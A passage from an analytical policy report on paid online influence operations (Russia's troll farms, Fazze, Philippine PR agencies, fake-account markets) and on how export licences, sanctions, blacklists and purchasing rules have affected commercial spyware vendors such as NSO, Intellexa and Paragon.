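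Prigozhin's catering group, Concord, which had state contracts to feed Russian schoolchildren and soldiers, funded the troll farm. The fullest account of this funding is an FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against the chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova. Each month she sent Concord a budget for a dozen related companies. Concord paid through about fourteen bank accounts in its affiliates' names and recorded the payments as software support. Spending in 2016 was about $12 million, and only some of the work targeted the United States.

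The budgets resembled a marketing agency's, with lines for bloggers, Facebook advertisements, rented software that managed Twitter posts, and garbage disposal. In the first half of 2018 the companies budgeted about $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, only about 0.6 per cent of their planned spending. No court has tested these figures, since Khusyaynova has not stood trial. Prigozhin's admission supports the claim that he was in charge, but not the details of the accounts.

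The agency hired through ordinary job websites. Vitaly Bespalov, an aspiring journalist from Siberia, told Time that in 2015 he answered an advertisement for a "content manager" at 45,000 roubles a month, then about $700. Another recruit told RFE/RL that she earned 40,000 roubles when most journalists made 25,000 to 30,000.

Staff who posted for American audiences earned more. The Russian business outlet RBC investigated their department in 2017 and found that it had 80 to 90 employees at its height. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory Methods and Figures Revealed* (2024) gives the monthly pay as 60,000 roubles for the lowest rank and 120,000 for managers. In its own summary of RBC's findings, Mother Jones (2017) puts the lowest pay at 55,000 roubles, plus bonuses based on audience reactions. Such bonuses reward posts that get reactions, whether or not the posts change anyone's mind.

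The best evidence on the backgrounds of the agency's staff is 350 CVs that former employees posted on two Russian job sites. Poliakoff and Toepfl, in *Prigozhin's propaganda team*, found that the median age was 26 and that more than a quarter had never had a job before. About a fifth had studied journalism, public relations or advertising, and only one in seven reported advanced English. The researchers conclude that the agency was built like a mid-sized PR or media company. The sample is biased because a former intelligence officer would have little reason to describe the work on a public job site. Still, the CVs match what recruits told reporters.

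Some managers may have had more relevant training. Acquaintances of Robert and Maria Bovda, whom US prosecutors charged in 2018, said online that the couple had studied psychology at St Petersburg State University. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018) found that a Robert Bovda had defended a thesis there in 2011 on loneliness among elderly people.

The agency does not fit the phrase "for hire" well, because Prigozhin owned it and was its main funder. *Understanding Mass Influence* (University of Melbourne, 2023) describes it as a private enterprise that worked on behalf of the Russian government. But Google's analysts found that several of its campaigns also promoted his businesses (Tong and Gidwani, *Russian oligarch's business interests align with influence operations*, 2022). He probably expected the Kremlin to reward him with favour and contracts, which would make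 the arrangement closer to an investment than a sale.

American measures slowed the agency only briefly, if at all. A grand jury indicted Prigozhin, twelve staff and three companies in February 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, but prosecutors did not allege that the operation had changed the 2016 election result. They later dropped the case against Concord. US Cyber Command also cut the troll farm's internet access around the 2018 midterm elections. Staff could still change employers. Poliakoff and Toepfl found moves to Prigozhin's Patriot Media Group in 32 of the CVs, often with an identical job description.

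### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company run by the political consultant Ilya Gambashidze, took its orders more directly from the Kremlin. With a sister company, Struktura, it ran Doppelgänger, the operation behind the X accounts that Alethea tracked. Staff bought web addresses resembling those of real newspapers, such as the Washington Post, and paid in cryptocurrency to hide who was buying. They used social media to send readers to the copied sites. The operation's aims included reducing support for Ukraine and influencing foreign elections, according to the US Justice Department's case as summarised in *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025).

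Someone leaked the company's internal files in 2024. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), a Psychological Defence Agency report by James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia of Lund University, uses them to assess what the company could do. Journalists have also published many of the figures. The company counted 33.9 million comments from its accounts in the first four months of 2024, about 280,000 a day.

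The agency also had political targets. In *'Engineering Human Souls'*, the newsletter writer pdjukes describes one internal paper that defined success in Germany as the far-right AfD reaching 20 per cent in the polls, and another that set the same figure for the National Rally in France. The AfD won 20.8 per cent in the February 2025 election, but German voters had many other reasons to move towards the party, and the published files don't show how much, if anything, the agency contributed.

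The agency had a motive to overstate its success, since it needed the Kremlin to renew its budget. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied the leak, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that the agency collected Western reports exposing Doppelgänger and presented them as proof of its impact.

The European Union sanctioned the agency in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. In September 2024 the US government seized 32 of the operation's web domains. Sanctions freeze the target's assets and forbid companies to do business with it, but CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the agency used Meta's advertising system to spread propaganda across Europe. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found that misleading political advertisements could still get through if the buyer left off the "political" label.

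The sanctions did not end the wider operation either. In May 2026, DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* still described a working network of copied news sites, Telegram channels and X accounts. The posts Alethea counted date from that October. The agency's client, staff and offices are in Russia, where Western sanctions have little force.

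The Kremlin gave money and instructions to Gambashidze's company, a consultancy that already existed, much as the Pentagon did with Bell Pottinger. Nobody has shown that the Russian state taught the company how to run personas.

### Fazze

In May 2021 Fazze, which called itself a London public relations agency, offered on behalf of a client to pay French and German social media influencers to spread false claims about Pfizer's Covid vaccine. A three-page document set out what to say and on which platforms. Some of the influencers published the offer instead. Influencers in Brazil and India posted videos that echoed the script to hundreds of thousands of viewers, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the Deccan Herald.

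There was no sign of a company at the London address. Job postings and LinkedIn profiles described Fazze as part of AdNow, a Moscow firm that places advertisements on websites, and some of Fazze's web domains were registered in AdNow's name. Reviews by other businesses suggested that AdNow was struggling. That August, Facebook removed about 300 accounts that it traced to Fazze and banned the firm.

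Parts of the script resembled promotional material for Sputnik V, a Russian vaccine. This makes a Russian client plausible, but the material was public and anyone could have copied it. No investigator has publicly identified the client. Fazze's known background is entirely in online advertising, where paying influencers to recommend or criticise a product is normal, but the false claims and the hidden client were new.

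### What became of Prigozhin's African network

Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after he led a mutiny against Russia's military leadership. People who had run influence work for him in Africa now work for a network that its staff call "The Company", which operates under the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Layan and Peruchon (2026), in *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs*, examined 76 of the network's leaked internal documents. European security sources and researchers on Russia judged the leak authentic.

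Maksim Sokolov headed the network's South African mission. Russian experts surveyed in 2022 had named him one of their country's best "political technologists", a Russian term for people who engineer campaigns. In the 2024 election his team worked against the Democratic Alliance, then South Africa's main opposition party. A month before the vote, the network set aside $118,000 for "special projects" in the country. Nearly a dozen South African influencers received an average of $150 per post on X. A local intermediary, paid $1,200 a month, dealt with influencers and online newspapers, so the influencers may not have known who was paying them.

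The network's campaigns had poor results, though it claimed success. It said 1.2 million people had seen a forged hotel booking meant to suggest that the party's president, Helen Zille, was having an affair with a younger colleague. Zille laughed and said she had never heard of it. Analysts at Murmur Intelligence found only 214 posts for another campaign, "DA Racists". In Namibia, the network's staff forged a letter about British funding for an opposition party and treated the British ambassador's denial as proof that the forgery had worked.

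Fikile Mbalula, the secretary general of South Africa's ruling ANC, told the reporters that his party had never sought or received Moscow's support. The documents record a meeting with him in December 2024, and hotel bookings from 2018 show that Prigozhin's employees paid for an earlier visit to Moscow.

These people moved from a private network into an intelligence service. *From Faking Online Content to Orchestrating Its Creation by Public Workers* (Poliakoff, 2025) describes a similar change inside Russia. The Internet Research Agency's work passed to Patriot Media Group, and a newer organisation, ANO Dialog, now combines propaganda with digital surveillance in close cooperation with the state.

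### The Philippine advertising trade

For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), the academics Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed 20 people in the Philippines who designed or carried out online political campaigns. They found a hierarchy like that of an advertising agency.

The top tier consisted of executives from advertising and public relations firms who promoted consumer brands and took political clients on the side. They decided what a politician should stand for and which rival to attack, as they would for a product. Below them, anonymous influencers ran joke or pop-culture accounts with roughly 50,000 to 2 million followers and turned the executives' brief into hashtags and memes. Many of these influencers had day jobs in computing or online marketing. Workers in the lowest tier, including recent graduates, freelancers and politicians' own office staff, ran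 fake personas that shared and praised the influencers' posts.

Pay followed the same order. Strategists charged consultancy fees, influencers earned according to the reach they delivered, and persona operators had daily quotas of posts or comments. Most of the work was short-term and project-based, without the protections of a regular job. Hardly anyone described themselves as a troll. Strategists could tell themselves they were doing ordinary brand work, and operators could tell themselves they were only following a script.

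Nic Gabunada was an advertising and television sales executive before he ran Rodrigo Duterte's social media campaign for the 2016 presidential election. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts that it said belonged to a network he had organised. Some campaigners went into government. Duterte appointed Mocha Uson, an entertainer and blogger who had supported him online, as an assistant secretary in the presidential communications office.

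In June 2025 OpenAI reported that Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company, had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments for TikTok and Facebook that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. Earlier that year Senator Francis Tolentino had accused the Chinese embassy in Manila of hiring another marketing firm, infinitUs, to run a troll farm. He showed a Senate hearing a cheque for 930,000 pesos, about $16,000. InfinitUs denied the accusation, but Reuters later published evidence from documents and former staff that the firm had run fake accounts for the embassy.

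The trade also exists outside the Philippines. In 2020, Facebook removed a network of fake Bolivian citizen groups and fact-checkers that Stanford researchers traced to CLS Strategies, a Washington communications firm. CLS put its regional head on leave but disputed that the work was foreign interference.

### What the market sells, and for how much

Nobody has a reliable figure for the industry's revenue. Oxford University researchers counted 65 firms offering such services in 2020, with campaigns in 48 countries, nearly twice as many countries as the year before. Closer attention after Cambridge Analytica may explain part of that increase. Gouliev (2026) examined more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web in *Disinformation-as-a-Service*, a study in the bulletin of the EU's police training agency, CEPOL. Sellers there offer fake engagement, amplification of a chosen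 story and targeting as separate services, which buyers can combine into a campaign.

Fake accounts are the cheapest part of these operations. Sellers keep racks of SIM cards to receive platforms' confirmation codes for customers, a kind of service Team Jorge appears to have used. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks the daily price of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms.

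| Where the account appears to be from | Average price of one verification, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers think that expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules explain the high prices in Japan and Australia. Quality also varies between sellers. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another.

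Verifying an account on X or Instagram costs an average of 10 cents worldwide. At that price, verifying the 30,000 profiles Team Jorge claimed to control would cost about $3,000, if every verification worked. Most of the cost of a convincing persona is in its history and the person or software running it.

The price of an account also rose in the 30 days before 61 national elections, by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. Both apps show a user's phone number, so a persona needs a local one. The researchers found no such pattern on Facebook or Instagram, where an account from any country will do. They attribute the rise to influence operations, but legitimate campaigns and election-season scammers may also want local numbers.

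In 2019 the security company Recorded Future invented a business and hired two sellers on Russian-language criminal forums, one to praise it and the other to ruin its reputation. Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence* puts the total cost at $6,050. Both sellers placed articles in media outlets and created social media accounts to support them. The seller hired to attack the invented business also offered to file a false police complaint accusing it of human trafficking. The test showed that anyone could buy the service, but did not show whether it would change real customers' minds.

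### Rules for former officials and defence contractors

| Case | Where the skills came from | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Graduates, journalists and marketers on the open job market | A private company that served the state, then Prigozhin's media group |
| Social Design Agency | Political consulting | Work ordered by the Kremlin |
| Fazze | Online advertising | An unidentified client |
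| "The Company" in Africa | Prigozhin's private network | Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Philippine agencies | Consumer advertising and public relations | Politicians, and sometimes government jobs |

Restrictions on what former intelligence and military staff could sell would have covered almost no one in these cases. A rule for defence contractors might technically have covered Concord, because it fed Russian soldiers, but the Russian government, which benefited from the troll farm, would have had to enforce it. Similar rules in democracies would not cover a Manila advertising executive or a Moscow website-advertising firm.

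Restrictions on former officials could still be worth having for skills that are hard to buy. Tal Hanan could open a politician's Telegram account, and SCL sent researchers to interview people in their own language. Sellers in the online marketplaces mostly offer volume, and according to the New York Times article, for-hire campaigns are rarely as sophisticated as those of government hackers. Such restrictions would therefore mainly affect the expensive end of the trade, where clients pay for access or expertise.

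At the cheap end of the market, a government has to regulate the service regardless of who sells it. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir of INSS argue that measures against named actors work badly because a client who loses one supplier can buy the same service from another. They want governments to target the shared infrastructure. Britain made SIM farms illegal in April 2025. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers suspended verifications from Russian numbers as of September 2025 but kept selling those from other countries. A national ban can evidently remove one country's numbers from sale, which would matter most on apps like WhatsApp, where a persona needs a local number.

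## Spyware firms and the controls placed on them

Until about fifteen years ago, few people outside intelligence services had the skills to hack a modern phone without its owner noticing. Former intelligence staff took those skills to private firms, and governments then tried to restrain the trade with export licences, blacklists, sanctions, a purchasing rule and limits on former staff. No other state skill sold privately has faced so many controls, so commercial spyware is the closest available test of how controls might affect influence-for-hire.

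Influence operations also use stolen messages. In 2019 Krzysztof Brejza was running the Polish opposition's parliamentary campaign when someone hacked his phone with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. The Citizen Lab counted 33 intrusions that year. According to the Associated Press, state television broadcast doctored versions of messages stolen from his phone. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that prosecutors have charged nine people in Poland's surveillance inquiry. Tusk accuses NSO of having had access to the data, but the company has long denied any role in operating Pegasus.

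Spyware should be easier to control than persuasion in one respect. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits, so customers depend on the vendor for updates. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) reports that Paragon Solutions, another vendor founded in Israel, claims its system stops working in about 12 hours without updates. A government that can put pressure on the vendor can therefore put pressure on its customers too. A firm that has taught a ministry to run fake personas, as BlackCore apparently did in Angola, has no similar control over the ministry afterwards.

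### Where the engineers came from

NSO's best-known founders, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie, were start-up entrepreneurs. But Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times Magazine in January 2022 that nearly all of NSO's research team were veterans of Israeli intelligence, and that many had served in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. NSO gained people trained in the unit, but nobody has published evidence that it took the unit's code.

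Intelligence veterans also founded other spyware vendors. Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Unit 8200, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, were among Paragon's founders. Tal Dilian commanded a secret technology unit in Israeli military intelligence before founding Intellexa, the group of companies that sells the Predator spyware.

The American case is better documented, because one participant talked to reporters and three others settled with prosecutors. In January 2019, Reuters described Project Raven, in which more than a dozen former American intelligence staff worked in Abu Dhabi for the United Arab Emirates. Its sources included Lori Stroud, a former operative who had previously worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The staff chose targets, prepared the attacks and broke into the devices of foreign governments, militants, human rights activists and journalists.

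The project began under CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor that worked with the US State Department's permission. Around the start of 2016, the Emirates moved it to a local company, DarkMatter, and the Americans had to choose between joining DarkMatter and going home. Some who stayed used a tool called Karma. An operator entered a phone number or email address, and Karma could take photographs, messages and passwords from the target's iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Reuters reported that the team used it on hundreds of people, until Apple's updates made it much less effective in late 2017. Stroud left after discovering that DarkMatter was also targeting Americans.

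Project Raven meets the first two parts of the migration test more clearly than any influence firm, except perhaps SCL. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because DarkMatter was a private company but its customer was the state it was based in. The Emirates were in effect buying a ready-made intelligence service.

### Limits on former intelligence staff

In September 2021 three former American operatives, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, reached a settlement with the US Justice Department. They agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 respectively, cooperate with investigators, and accept a lifetime ban on US security clearances and limits on their future work. In return, prosecutors deferred the charges for three years.

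Prosecutors based part of the case on arms export law, arguing that the men had supplied a "defense service" to a foreign company without a State Department licence. American arms rules cover assistance as well as exported goods, so the government could apply them to people working in Abu Dhabi. The men had worked under CyberPoint's licence and knew that DarkMatter needed its own. The project was also well documented, which made it easier to prosecute.

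A US law of March 2022 bars intelligence staff in designated sensitive posts from working on security or intelligence for a foreign government, or for a company it controls or largely finances, for 30 months after they leave. They must also report such jobs for several years. Congress later made the ban permanent for a short list of countries that includes China and Russia.

No prosecution under the law is publicly known, which could mean that staff obey it or that nobody checks. The law would have barred someone from going straight from the NSA to DarkMatter, but it probably would not bar the same person from immediately joining an American-owned spyware vendor. It applies only where a foreign government controls or funds the employer. It also does not cover veterans of Unit 8200, who are more common in the industry than NSA veterans.

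### Export licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to license exports of arms and dual-use goods on shared lists. It has no enforcement powers, and each member copies the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, meaning software that gets past a device's defences to extract data or take control.

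The members listed the systems and software used to create, deliver or command an intruding program, along with the technology for developing it, but not the program itself. They hoped this would cover a vendor's control centre without treating every owner of an infected laptop as an exporter of malware.

Security researchers thought the controls were still far too broad. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone must often write code to prove that it is real, then send the code and an explanation to the manufacturer abroad. That explanation looks much like technology for developing intrusion software. The US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences to keep fixing its own products.

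The department withdrew the draft, and American negotiators went back to the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who in December 2017 exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber attacks. American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. The delay did harm, but the researchers' objection was correct, and the final text protects people who fix security flaws in phones.

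Export licensing hurt two European vendors. In 2015, leaked internal files showed that Hacking Team, a Milan firm, had sold to repressive governments. The next year, Italy withdrew the firm's blanket export permission and required it to get approval for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The FinFisher companies had already become insolvent.

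Hacking Team's business continued under a new owner, which bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced a new spyware program, Dante, to Memento, whose chief executive confirmed to TechCrunch that the program was the company's.

Israel is not a Wassenaar member but licenses spyware under the 2007 law that also covers companies like Tal Hanan's Demoman. Israeli officials approved the sales that made NSO notorious. In *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda among the approved buyers. Israel used the licences as diplomatic favours as well as controls, so the system restrained vendors mainly when that suited Israel's foreign policy.

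Israel tightened its export controls for a time in November 2021. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the list of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. The cuts removed Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Morocco and Mexico and left mostly Western democracies. In December the ministry began requiring buyers to declare that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime.

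The shorter list removed some of the worst customers, but it relied on the assumption that democracies can be trusted, and Italy remained on it. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that someone had used Paragon's spyware, Graphite, to target about 90 of its users in various countries. The Citizen Lab confirmed that journalists and activists in Italy had been targeted or had their devices infected.

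The European Union's dual-use regulation took effect in September 2021, two months before Israel cut the number of countries its firms could sell cyber tools to. EU members already required export licences for listed spyware. The new rules also let officials require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if a buyer might use them for internal repression or serious human rights abuses, and they oblige exporters who know of such a risk to report it.

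The regulation's weakness is that 27 national authorities apply it. In November 2021 Greece granted Intellexa licences to export Predator to Madagascar, as the Greek government later acknowledged to the New York Times. Intellexa had moved to Greece from Cyprus, also an EU country, where police seized a surveillance van in 2019 after Dilian showed it to a Forbes reporter.

### The Entity List and NSO

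The US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List on 3 November 2021, along with Candiru, another Israeli spyware firm. American companies then needed a licence to sell to either firm, which officials would normally refuse. The listing did not ban anyone from buying Pegasus, NSO's spyware.

In 2020, NSO had close to 750 staff and more than 60 customers in over 35 countries. The Media Line's *Israel's NSO Group at Risk of Defaulting on Debt of $500 Million* gives its revenue that year as $243 million and its operating profit, before depreciation and amortisation, as $99 million. It owed about $500 million, five times that profit. Less than three weeks after the listing, the credit-rating firm Moody's cut NSO to eight levels below investment grade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Spyware Firm NSO Seen at Risk of Default as Sales Drop* (2021).

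NSO Group laid off about 100 people in August 2022 and replaced its chief executive. It then defaulted, and its creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*. NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and its bank balance fell to $5.1 million, as CTech's *NSO seeks new trial after $168 million jury verdict in WhatsApp case* reports from court testimony.

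In the autumn of 2025, American investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, agreed to buy NSO for tens of millions of dollars. A 2019 buyout had valued it at about $1 billion, although the two figures may treat its debts differently. Israel's defence export agency had to approve the sale, so the licensing system covered the company's ownership as well as its customers.

It is hard to say how much of this fall the listing caused. NSO was also paying to fight lawsuits from WhatsApp and Apple, and Israel shortened its list of permitted countries the same month. International reporting in July 2021 had embarrassed NSO's customers, and a company with less debt might have survived a bad year. Moody's attributed part of the risk to the American restrictions, which is the best independent evidence that they mattered.

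Accounts of NSO's recovery conflict. CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* cites people familiar with the company who said it had nearly returned to break-even, and even to a slight profit, under Lavie. That May, its chief executive had testified that it was struggling "to keep our heads above water". The chief executive was arguing that NSO could not pay damages, while the other account appeared as the company was being sold, so both sides had reasons to slant the figures.

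NSO is trying hard to get off the list. Panagiotopoulos counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024 and another $190,000 in 2025. In November 2025 the company made David Friedman its chairman. Friedman was Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel, and he has promised to use his ties to the administration to win American police forces as customers. Panagiotopoulos thinks an American corporate structure could make the listing irrelevant, because the list applies only to foreign companies.

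Since then, a private lawsuit has probably hurt NSO as much as any regulator has. WhatsApp sued over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 of its users. A judge found NSO liable in late 2024, and a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.25 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

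NSO has appealed. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO was still targeting WhatsApp users (WhatsApp, 2026). WhatsApp is NSO's opponent in the litigation, but there is other evidence that Pegasus remains in use. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers had detected Pegasus being used against critics of Serbia's government weeks before parliamentary elections. The confirmed and suspected targets included a university rector and a prosecutor.

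### Sanctions on Intellexa

Intellexa was a harder target than NSO because its companies were spread across Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and other countries. The Commerce Department listed four of them in July 2023. On 5 March 2024 the US Treasury went further and imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies. These were the first US sanctions on people for misuse of commercial spyware. A second round in September added five people and another company. Foreign banks usually avoid anyone under Treasury sanctions, so the effect reaches beyond American companies.

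Two months after the first round, an unknown person was using Predator against Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist who then led the country's journalists' union. Amnesty International's *Angola* reports that the operator used a common Angolan name on WhatsApp and posed as a member of a group of students interested in the country's affairs. After some friendly conversation, the operator sent the first infected link on 3 May 2024.

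Cândido appears to have opened a link the next day, and Amnesty's technicians found traces of Predator running on his iPhone. Restarting the phone that evening seems to have removed it. The operator sent 11 more links up to 16 June, disguised as news articles and ordinary websites, but all apparently failed. Amnesty could not identify the government behind the attack.

The case shows that the sanctions did not end the use of Predator. Amnesty dates its use in Angola to early 2023 at the latest, so the customer may have kept using what it had already bought, and the case does not show that Intellexa won new business. But spyware needs support, and leaked Intellexa material that Amnesty and its partners published in December 2025 includes a training video in which staff appeared to have remote access to customers' systems. If Intellexa still had that access in 2024, it chose to keep serving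 its customers.

Sanctions seem to have delayed Intellexa and cost it money without closing it. Recorded Future's analysts saw Predator's servers go quiet after the exposure and sanctions of early 2024, then found new ones that September with extra layers to hide the customers. Amnesty has confirmed a 2025 attack on a human rights lawyer in Pakistan.

The Treasury then eased the controls in December 2025 by removing three people from the list, including Hamou. It did not remove Dilian. A US official told Reuters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. According to LAist's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, a Greek court convicted one of the three in February 2026 in connection with Predator abuses.

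### The American rule on buying, and Paragon

Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States, or a significant risk that foreign governments will misuse it, for instance to target Americans or abuse human rights. The White House said at the time that at least 50 American officials abroad were suspected or confirmed targets of commercial spyware.

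The order's test covers a vendor's other customers, which is unusual for a purchasing rule. An agency can refuse a product that works perfectly because the seller also supplies a repressive government, and it can give a vendor credit for ending a contract that created the risk. The order therefore uses US government spending to influence sales that US law does not reach.

The order has large gaps. *Spy Games*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the order does not apply to spyware the government makes itself and does not mention state or local police. An agency can still buy commercial spyware if it decides for itself that the risk is not significant.

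The first public test of the order came in September 2024, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary without competitive bidding. The Biden administration stopped the work on 8 October, about a week after the press reported the deal, to review whether it complied with the order. Poulson reports in *ICE reactivated its $2 million contract with Israeli spyware firm Paragon* that ICE lifted the stop on 30 August 2025. Access Now cautions that the restart does not prove that the review was completed.

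The Florida private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, an American cyber contractor. Israeli media reported a price of $500 million, plus up to $400 million more if Paragon met its targets. Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that American ownership let ICE get around an order aimed at spyware under foreign control.

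A change of owner addresses the worry that a foreign government could use the vendor to spy on Americans, but not the worry about misuse by customers, which the Italian scandal had raised. Paragon responded to that scandal by ending its contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services after, by its account, the authorities declined its help in finding out whether someone had used Graphite against a journalist. Cancelling a contract is one of the steps the order encourages. However, Sandvik, citing Wired, notes that Paragon has no technical means of knowing whether customers misuse its software, so it will not learn of another case until the victims do.

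The federal contract notice shows that the deal closed on 20 January 2026. On 1 April the acting director of ICE, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved spyware for investigators working on foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl. He certified that the spyware complied with the order but did not name the product. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security denied any relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. The department would not say whether agents could still use Paragon's tools through a third party.

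On 23 July 2026, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, wrote to ICE to demand its contract files and the notifications that the order requires agencies to send to the White House. His staff had been asking for a briefing since December 2025 and had received no substantive answer. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* describes records so heavily redacted that they reveal almost nothing about what ICE bought.

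The order delayed one purchase by almost eleven months and gave Congress a list of documents to ask for. Without an outside body to check an agency's certificate, it can do little more when the agency's leaders want the tool.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on standards for responsible trade in hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states on regulating their vendors and controlling their own use of the tools. The code has no inspectors or penalties. Israel, where many of the best-known vendors began, was not among its first backers.

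NSO's transparency report already mentions its participation in the process, and Friedman has said that the company's safeguards follow the same principles. French and British officials told reporters that they had never invited NSO, which had answered a public consultation open to anyone. Because the code is voluntary and has no membership test, vendors can advertise a connection to it before governments have anything to enforce.

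### Where the American measures stand

| Measure | Adopted | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List: NSO and Candiru | November 2021 | NSO was still on it in spring 2026 and lobbying to leave. No removal has come to light |
| Limits on former intelligence staff | March 2022 | In force. No known prosecution |
| Executive order on federal use | March 2023 | In force. The Trump White House reportedly has no plan to cancel it |
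| Entity List: Intellexa companies | July 2023 | No removal has come to light |
| Treasury sanctions on Intellexa | March and September 2024 | Three people removed in December 2025. Dilian and the companies remain |
| ICE's contract with Paragon | September 2024 | Closed on 20 January 2026. ICE uses spyware from a vendor it will not name |

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told NPR that the country was "starting to see erosion" of its position. The formal loss is small, since only the three sanctions have been lifted. The larger change is in who the government seems willing to do business with.

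### Restraint or relocation

People who think the controls worked can point to the American market. The FBI tested NSO's Pegasus and seriously considered using it. The United States would have been NSO's most valuable customer, but it blacklisted the company instead. NSO was worth about $1 billion in 2019 and later sold for a small fraction of that. Another Israeli vendor, QuaDream, closed in 2023, soon after The Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its work.

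Investors noticed these controls. In May 2024 the private equity firm Paladin Capital Group, which had once backed a maker of offensive hacking tools, organised a pledge not to invest in spyware, and eight more funds signed it. Aaron Cooper, a former White House legal adviser, told The Record that a costly verdict against NSO might lead other investors to do the same. The controls may also have changed what vendors are prepared to sell. Paragon built its reputation on a promise to supply only democracies, which would have been worth much less if American agencies had not begun asking about vendors' other customers.

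Despite these controls, the skills are still for sale. Jim Lewis, a veteran Washington cyber expert, compared action against NSO to plugging one hole in a boat that has ten, because "the talent will go elsewhere and build the same products". NSO's chief executive testified that he believed several competitors had developed comparable tools since 2019, Courthouse News reported. He had an interest in making NSO look like one vendor among many, but Paragon and Intellexa show that he was right.

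Haaretz and TechCrunch have described a cluster of small hacking firms in Barcelona, some staffed by Israelis who left after their government tightened export licensing. Sun, taxes and cheaper housing also drew them there. They are still subject to export law, since Spain belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and applies the EU's dual-use regulation. But the Spanish ministry has less experience of the spyware trade than the Israeli one, which had just cut its list of approved export destinations.

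Counts of the spyware industry have risen, but they are poor evidence of whether it is growing or shrinking. In *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Messieh (2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, including 49 vendors and 95 investors. The Atlantic Council's update a year later had 561 entities in 46 countries. The map goes back to 1992 and keeps companies that have closed, so its total can hardly fall, and part of any increase comes from better research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought spyware, and in 2026 that about 100 had access to it. Those two figures are also hard to compare, because the first counts countries that bought spyware and the second counts countries with access to it.

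The update lists 20 American investors that had not previously been recorded, bringing the total to 31, more than for any other country. American funds were investing in spyware firms while American officials were sanctioning the trade. The takeovers of Paragon and NSO fit this pattern. According to the Israeli press, Candiru's business also went to an American buyer in 2025.

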